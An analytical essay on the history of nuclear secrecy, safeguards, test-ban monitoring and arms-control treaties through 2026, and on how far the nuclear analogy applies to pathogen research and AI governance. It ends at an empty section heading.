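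News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and nobody knew whether it did. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter said a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Joliot's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

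The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed to take part despite his doubts.

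Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had also misled him into thinking the main result was already public. Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). This prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

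Joliot's group decided the matter for everyone by refusing, which resembles the unilateralist's curse. But Joliot also faced competition for credit, which makes researchers reluctant to wait alone. The scheme protected his claim to a discovery, but not his funding if others broke the agreement.

OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. It revived within a year. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but complied when a senior colleague asked too. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element,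 later named plutonium.

In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. France was then falling to the German army, and scientists who would have objected six months earlier agreed. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The committee soon controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

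German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker gives the measurement less weight, because German army officials had evidence that purer carbon might work but judged it too expensive. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

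### Information that is secret from the start

The US Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. Government information is normally secret only if an official classifies it. Under the act, however, some information is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, unless officials have declassified it. This category covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government interprets the act as covering even designs that private citizens work out from public sources.

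The government tested this reading in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

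The doctrine has seldom stopped private research. In 2001 the US Department of Energy classified a private Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers, but this seems to be the only case of its kind. Officials have also declassified most reactor physics, beginning on a large scale in the 1950s. The law mainly protects weapon designs and some production methods.

### The plan for international ownership

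In 1946 the American government considered much more ambitious controls. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal to work out how the world could have nuclear energy without nuclear war. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's most influential physicist.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected a system in which nations ran their own plants and promised not to make bombs. The same plants can make reactor fuel and weapon material, so inspectors would have to guess at the owners' intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for weapons. Nations could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

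This would have made violations easy to recognise. If no country may own an enrichment plant, inspectors who find one don't need to ask what it is for. Political scientists who study arms control use the word distinguishability for how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use of a technology from a forbidden one. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and, the consultants thought, at least a year before the violator had a usable arsenal.

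Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later. Under each side's plan, the other would have had to give up its main protection before it knew whether its rival would comply. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and reveal its uranium deposits while only the United States had bombs.

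Negotiations over the Baruch Plan had stalled by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that attributes the Soviet refusal to a belief that the plan would make American nuclear dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical proposals can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support may be weak or cynical. They also think that secrecy can harm policymaking, and that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy. The Baruch Plan is evidence of how hard it is to agree on international ownership, but nobody has found out whether ownership would work.

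### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, left nuclear plants under national control. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international safeguards. In return, they may develop nuclear energy, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

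Article IV of the treaty affirms a right to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", and the treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A country can thus lawfully acquire most of what it needs for a bomb, then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Its breakout time, the time from the first breach to a weapon, may be shorter than the notice period.

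Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the treaty's disarmament promise has no deadline. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. A government first declares all its nuclear material to the agency and describes the design of each plant, then keeps reporting what material enters, leaves or changes form.

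The next step is material accounting, which works much like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If staff measure only 517 kg, the plant has 3 kg of "material unaccounted for". In general:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A gap between the recorded and measured amounts of material doesn't prove theft, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Suppose a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its books have a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 260 kg. The agency therefore does not rely on a yearly balance at such plants.

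Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. If inspectors have measured a container and its seal is intact when they return, they usually don't need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. It is hard to restore after a break because inspectors have to measure everything again and may not know how much material there should be.

During inspections, staff compare the plant's records with its reports, count items, and measure a random sample. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Someone could take 8 kg by emptying ten of them. Inspectors who measured 52 containers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. Someone could instead take a little from every container, so inspectors also measure some containers very precisely.

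Environmental sampling can reveal activities that a country has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles collected, which may weigh less than a billionth of a gram. The proportions of uranium isotopes show how highly the uranium has been enriched. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had arrived on imported equipment. The agency's later findings broadly supported that explanation for most of the particles, so finding enriched uranium in a sample does not by itself show that the country enriched it.

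The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It aims to do so within about the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
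| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Critics consider the quantities too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less. The goals also describe when the agency hopes to detect a diversion, but not how anyone will respond.

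### How monitors detect nuclear tests

Among nuclear treaties, test bans come closest to restricting research, because designers use tests to find out whether a new weapon works. A 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit them everywhere, but it can't take effect until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

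The treaty's monitoring network is already operating. Its planned 321 stations use four methods. Seismic stations record ground vibrations, underwater microphones listen for explosions in the oceans, infrasound sensors pick up low-frequency sound in the air, and filters catch radioactive particles and gases. Analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake rock slides along a fault and sends out relatively stronger waves along the surface. In 2006 seismic stations detected North Korea's first test, although it released less energy than a thousand tons of TNT. About two weeks later, a station in Canada picked up traces of xenon gas consistent with the test.

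A country could hide a small test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. A test of a thousand tons could then look like one of 14 tons. But the cavity would be hard to dig in secret, and radioactive gas might leak out.

Very small tests still cause disputes. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of secret testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials later met quietly to discuss the allegations. On-site inspections could help settle such disputes, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

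### How American and Russian treaties counted weapons

Warheads are small and easy to hide, so treaties between the United States and Russia first limited what satellites could see. Later agreements came closer to counting the warheads.

| Agreement | What counted | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites and other intelligence |
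| START I (1991) | A fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, whatever it carried | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| New START (2010) | The warheads actually on each deployed missile, and one for each deployed bomber | The same, with up to 18 inspections a year |

Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads under its nose cone, which were covered to hide their design. The treaty counted bomber weapons less accurately. Each bomber counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 nuclear missiles, so 60 such bombers counted as 60 warheads instead of 960. The United States and Russia accepted this because bombers are slow and their weapons are usually in storage.

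New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates that each country has about 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, gives more than 5,000 each, which appears to include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

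Verification, or checking that the other parties to a restriction comply, failed before the treaty ended. The Los Angeles Times reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to respect the limits. Fox News reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept, and wanted a new treaty that included China. China has more than 600 warheads, and has long said that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first.

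The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for quick talks. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported from Moscow that there was no dialogue. Kimball wrote from Washington in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either country. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable.

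The end of the treaty shows how quickly governments can lose a system of limits and inspections that took decades to negotiate, though it does not mean that either arsenal has grown.

### The number of armed states

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1980 there were probably six, or seven counting India, which had exploded a device in 1974. There are now nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

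This is a much better result than Kennedy expected, but the treaty isn't the only reason. Some countries relied on an ally's weapons, some gave up their programmes under American pressure, and many never wanted a bomb. The early forecasts may also have been too high because they assumed that countries able to build weapons would do so. Nobody can say how many armed states there would be without controls, but the ways the controls failed in particular countries are clearer.

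Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Inspectors still missed its secret programme to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, even though some of the work took place in other buildings at a site they visited. They learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA had mainly verified what governments declared, so in 1997 it introduced an Additional Protocol that countries can choose to accept. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. It also requires governments to report some research related to nuclear fuel, even when it involves no nuclear material, but allows them to continue that research.

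In early 2003 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own investigators later also found no active programme.

In North Korea, inspectors found the problem early but couldn't make the government comply, so better instruments would have made little difference. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and threatened to leave the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

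Iran is a more complicated case, because the agreement restricting its programme worked only for a time. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep only a small stock, which lengthened its estimated breakout time from a few months to about a year. It also agreed not to carry out certain activities that could help it design a bomb, including simulating nuclear explosions with computer models. This was a rare restriction on research itself. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually exceeded its limits.

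Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* reports the agency's estimate that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of a report by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gives this sequence and adds that a September agreement on resuming inspections lasted only until 20 November, when Iran declared it void.

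Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its board, but another war began in February 2026. In June, Grossi expected an interim deal between the United States and Iran to bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). They had still not returned in November. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, and the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

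Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister also suggests in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) that inspecting the damaged sites would probably help the Americans judge how well their weapons worked. Grossi replies that technical steps need not wait for a wider political deal.

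The missing uranium does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. Iran may be less able to make one than before, because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. But the strikes also reduced what outsiders could know about Iran's capabilities. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, and it had not been able to check this stock for about 17 months.

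### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) question the common assumption that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would remain forever, even if every country gave them up. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. They interviewed dozens of people who had worked at the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs could not replace judgment, which new staff acquired by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

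MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the first bomb programmes. They found that later countries did not need much less time than the first, which suggests that written information is not enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years after Hiroshima to test a copy. Britain tested its first bomb more than five years after deciding to build one, though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design and testing stopped for long enough, the skills would die out with the people who had them. Another country could reinvent the weapons, but it would have to do much of the work again.

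A later American problem supports part of their argument. Some American warheads contain a secret material code-named Fogbank, which the government stopped making around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records existed and most of the experienced staff had left. The new material did not work properly at first. Engineers eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, though the earlier workers had not known it. The government lost the ability to make Fogbank in less than twenty years, but recovered it within a few years.

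Critics argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier for simpler weapons. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Experts considered their design credible, but nobody built it, so the physicists never faced the practical difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise. Kemp (2014) has stronger evidence in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. He finds that several countries developed centrifuges for enriching uranium with small teams and little or no foreign help, so a determined newcomer could acquire the necessary skills.

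The comparison of bomb programmes is also hard to interpret. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks its speed depended largely on how soon it could get enough uranium. If he is right, the four years reflect how hard uranium was to get and are weak evidence about tacit knowledge.

The importance of tacit knowledge probably depends on the weapon. A compact modern warhead requires skills that people can lose. The Hiroshima bomb was simpler: it fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and its designers were confident enough to use it without a full test. A country with enough of that uranium would need much less specialist skill to copy it. The skills behind advanced warheads would disappear only if every weapons laboratory stopped work for roughly the length of a career, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has closed its laboratories.

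## Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and people who want to restrict other research often take this as evidence that governments can contain a dangerous technology. The argument works only if the new technology resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that made them possible to control. Often it doesn't, although one of the differences makes restriction easier to agree on.

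### What people borrow from nuclear history

Most recent writing on the comparison concerns artificial intelligence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the IAEA's safeguards as the model that people cite most often for governing AI internationally. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works of this kind in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and kept those that used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. They fall into four areas:

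- **Early development:** how scientists and governments responded to nuclear technology when it was new.
- **Strategy:** how rival powers might avoid war or a reckless race.
- **International agreements:** whether AI needs an equivalent of the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **Domestic safety rules:** what AI regulators could learn from the licensing of nuclear power stations.

Supporters and critics of "the nuclear comparison" may mean different things by it. Someone who wants AI companies to show that their systems are safe, as reactor operators must, is borrowing from power station regulation, so the collapse of a missile treaty is not an objection to their proposal.

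Hatz finds three uses of the comparison that don't require the technologies to be very similar. Some writers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into a proposal that rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure needed for it. Others look for warnings. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even strict secrecy would give a leading AI project little time before its rivals caught up, so it shouldn't leave safety research until the end. Still others use the comparison to widen the range of options, since governments once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium and similarly radical ideas may deserve a hearing today.

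Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review was less likely to include writers who simply consider the comparison misleading. The three uses also don't justify a restriction. For instance, a precedent for thinking boldly is not evidence that a bold plan would work. Supporters who want to justify a restriction by comparison with nuclear control have to show that the reasons for control are similar in both cases.

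### Accidents and deliberate use

Nuclear safeguards mainly guard against governments diverting civilian material to military use, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains. A government has to decide to divert the material and then hide the diversion.

Limits on research often guard against accidents, but regulators also have to consider deliberate attacks. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) analyses two sets of incident records from laboratories at the second-highest safety level. Human error caused 67 per cent of the potential exposures to pathogens in one set and 79.3 per cent in the other. There is even less data on biological attacks than on accidents, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, but Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War killed at least tens of thousands of people.

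Deterrence works only against deliberate acts. Suppose a government would gain 10 units by using a weapon but expects a 50 per cent chance of retaliation, in which it would lose 100. It would lose 40 units on average (10 − 50), so it holds back. A technician who drops a flask makes no such calculation. The threat of punishment may make staff more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide accidents, and quarantine works only if someone reports the infection. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, base their estimate of the risk on four infections that American laboratories failed to detect or report.

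Some parts of nuclear history do concern accidents. Nuclear power stations report faults and near misses so that others can learn from them, which is a better model for a virus laboratory than inspections designed to catch cheats. Governments have also worried about accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and each side was safer if the other had them.

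### When a country fears its own accident

A nuclear bomb mainly endangers countries other than the one that builds it, but a dangerous virus also endangers the country that makes it. That country therefore has a reason to stop that a bomb-builder lacks. American scientists briefly had such a reason in 1942, when Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If calculations had confirmed the danger, the United States should have stopped even if Germany continued.

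Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically important field. They model two states that can each race or pause. Losing control of the technology would harm both states, whichever developed it.

A simpler game shows how this affects the decision. Two equally capable countries consider the same project. If only one continues, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both continue, neither gets ahead. Each project has an independent 15 per cent chance of an accident, the figure Roussel and colleagues use for racing. An accident cancels any advantage and harms both countries equally, and a second accident adds no further harm. The table shows one country's expected result, first for continuing and then for stopping.

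| Harm to each country from an accident | If the rival stops | If the rival continues | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident possible | 1 or 0 | 0 or −1 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.40 or 0 | −0.83 or −1.30 | Continue |
| 6 | −0.05 or 0 | −1.67 or −1.75 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | −0.65 or 0 | −2.78 or −2.35 | Stop |

When the harm is 3, both countries continue, although both would be better off if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 6, each country would stop if it were confident that the other would too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence. When the harm is 10, each country should stop whatever its rival does.

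Fear of an accident helps only if the harm is large compared with the advantage of winning. In this game, the harm must be more than 5.7 times as large for a country to stop, even if its rival does. If the chance of an accident were 1 per cent, the harm would have to be more than 99 times as large, so a government that considers an accident unlikely will behave much like one building nuclear weapons.

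Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a pause, though they think governments and the public are becoming more worried. In their fuller model, closely matched rivals are the most tempted to race, and a country that is behind may race even if the leader pauses. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The basic result doesn't depend on their views, but whether real governments fear an accident enough to pause needs independent evidence.

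### Agreement about the danger

After Hiroshima, no government could doubt that an atomic bomb would work or what it would do to a city. Governments argued about who should have the bomb and how to control it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that non-proliferation relies on a global consensus that came from this specific, destructive use of the technology.

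In other fields, experts still disagree about how great the danger is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people could not control a hostile superintelligence, but acknowledges that its likelihood is controversial.

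Fouchier's estimates for altered influenza viruses differ just as widely from those of Lipsitch and Inglesby. Estimates also change. Undark reports that Klotz now considers his 2012 estimates of laboratory escapes out of date.

Agreement about the danger doesn't guarantee a treaty. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, and McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that it took about 25 years to negotiate and implement a workable global agreement on non-proliferation. Restrictions can also come before any disaster. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, before anyone had built a reactor.

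If the harm is irreversible, evidence as clear as Hiroshima would come too late to prevent it. Supporters of a restriction have to make their case with weaker evidence than the founders of nuclear control had, so they can't assume that governments will accept the same sacrifices. The physicists of 1940 are a better precedent for them than the diplomats of 1946, because the physicists acted on measurements and a plausible mechanism.

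### How many failures a restriction can survive

Nuclear control has failed several times, yet many people consider it a success because far fewer countries have the bomb than President Kennedy feared. Each new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous, but acquiring a bomb is not itself an irreversible catastrophe, and other countries can still deter that state from using it.

With something that spreads or copies itself, a single breach of a restriction may be enough to cause the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. If *n* actors each have an independent probability *p* of breaching it, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 actors and a 1 per cent chance each, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. On average, 49.5 of the 50 actors would comply, which would be an excellent result for a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but there would still be about a 39 per cent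 chance of at least one breach.

| Number of actors | Chance that each one breaches | Chance of no breach | Chance of two breaches or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 1% | 61% | 99% |
| 200 | 1% | 13% | 68% |

These probabilities cover the whole life of the restriction. If each of the 50 actors had a 1 per cent chance of a breach *every year*, the chance of ten years without one would be less than 1 per cent. The formula assumes that breaches are independent. If the same crisis would lead many actors to breach together, the chance of no breach would be higher for the same average rate.

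Reducing the number of actors from 50 to 5 helps about as much as making each of the 50 ten times more reliable. Making breaches recoverable also helps. If health authorities could contain nine out of ten breaches, the 50 actors would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible harm.

Laboratory escapes are an intermediate case, because most would not start a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an infected worker would start one at between 1 and 30 per cent. Like Lipsitch and Galvani, they estimate a nearly 20 per cent chance of at least one infection across ten laboratories over ten years, so the pandemic risk would be between 0.2 and 5 per cent.

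Their worst case is much higher, at 27 per cent. It uses the government's first risk assessment for a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas, which implied a 70 per cent chance of an escape over 50 years. The government later reduced this to 0.11 per cent, but a National Research Council committee criticised that figure as overly optimistic. The Kansas assessment concerned foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, so it is a poor guide to human influenza. The worst case also combines the highest estimate at each step.

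The nuclear record therefore supports a restriction that only has to slow the spread of a technology, for example while scientists develop a vaccine. It gives much less support to a restriction that must prevent every breach for decades.

### Bomb material, hospital isotopes and viruses

The 2004 Fink Report, by a committee of the US National Research Council, compared pathogens with the uranium and plutonium in bombs and argued that nuclear-style control of materials would not work in biology. Nicholas Evans, in a chapter of the book edited by Rappert and Selgelid, agrees that the two are very different, but considers this the wrong comparison because bomb materials are a small and unusual group, whereas pathogens range from mild to devastating. He thinks pathogens are better compared with radionuclides in general, the radioactive materials that hospitals and industry use, most of which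 can't fuel a bomb.

| | Bomb material | Other radioactive material | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people can find it | A limited number of guarded sites | Hospitals, factories and some household products | Many laboratories, and often nature |
| How well owners can keep count | Well, by measuring quantities | Well for large sources, poorly for small ones | Poorly, because pathogens reproduce |
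| Worst likely result of misuse | A destroyed city | Poisoning or a contaminated district | For a few, a pandemic |

Ordinary radioactive materials have escaped control many times. In 1987 two men took a capsule of caesium-137 from an abandoned hospital site in Goiânia, Brazil. They meant no harm, but the material contaminated many people, four of whom died. In the United States, a 17-year-old named David Hahn collected radioactive material from smoke detectors, camping lanterns and antique clocks, and tried to build a reactor in his mother's potting shed. He failed, but the authorities had to clean up the hazardous waste.

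Evans expects similar problems in biology as equipment becomes cheaper and more people experiment at home. He concludes that controls can delay determined people but not stop them permanently, and that friends and neighbours may be the only ones able to notice a dangerous experiment in someone's house. He therefore wants governments to educate the public as well as scientists.

His comparison is useful for judging how people might get hold of dangerous materials, but it understates the possible harm. Radioactive contamination can last for decades, but it doesn't multiply as pathogens do. The most dangerous pathogens could be nearly as hard to track as hospital isotopes and do at least as much damage as a nuclear weapon. Experience with isotopes and nuclear weapons offers no tested way to control something with both properties.

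### The case against a non-proliferation model for AI

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter more than the similarities. They accept that both are dual use, could cause catastrophes and emerged during competition between great powers. Both also require finite physical inputs, such as enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and specialised chips for an advanced AI model.

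Nuclear technology has a clearer line between civilian and military use than AI does. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the same AI system might help one person design a medicine and another make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero exaggerate how clear the nuclear line is, since plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and some countries separate plutonium for reactor fuel that could also be used in bombs. Still, inspectors can measure how highly uranium has been enriched, and there is no equivalent measurement for a model's intended use.

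AI models are also easier to move than nuclear equipment. Other governments may notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, but anyone can copy a published model. Another difference is that private companies lead AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons have only military value, whereas AI is also valuable to the economy. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, but one that gives up advanced AI may lose income as well as military strength.

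Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI lacks the clear threshold that nuclear weapons have. Even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a limit that might seem arbitrary, and every country would have a reason to go a little beyond it.

Klyman and Piliero recommend limiting what states do with AI more than what they build. They base this partly on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. They also want companies to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release.

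Such rules suit harms that result from a government's choices, such as interfering in another country's politics. They work less well for irreversible harms, because these may come from an accident or from someone who never agreed to the rules. Klyman and Piliero say that once developers have built a dangerous model, preventing its misuse or spread will be almost impossible. If so, the best time to intervene is before anyone builds it, and their strong argument against trying to contain existing models also supports earlier limits on the most dangerous models.

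### Seeing how far a rival has got

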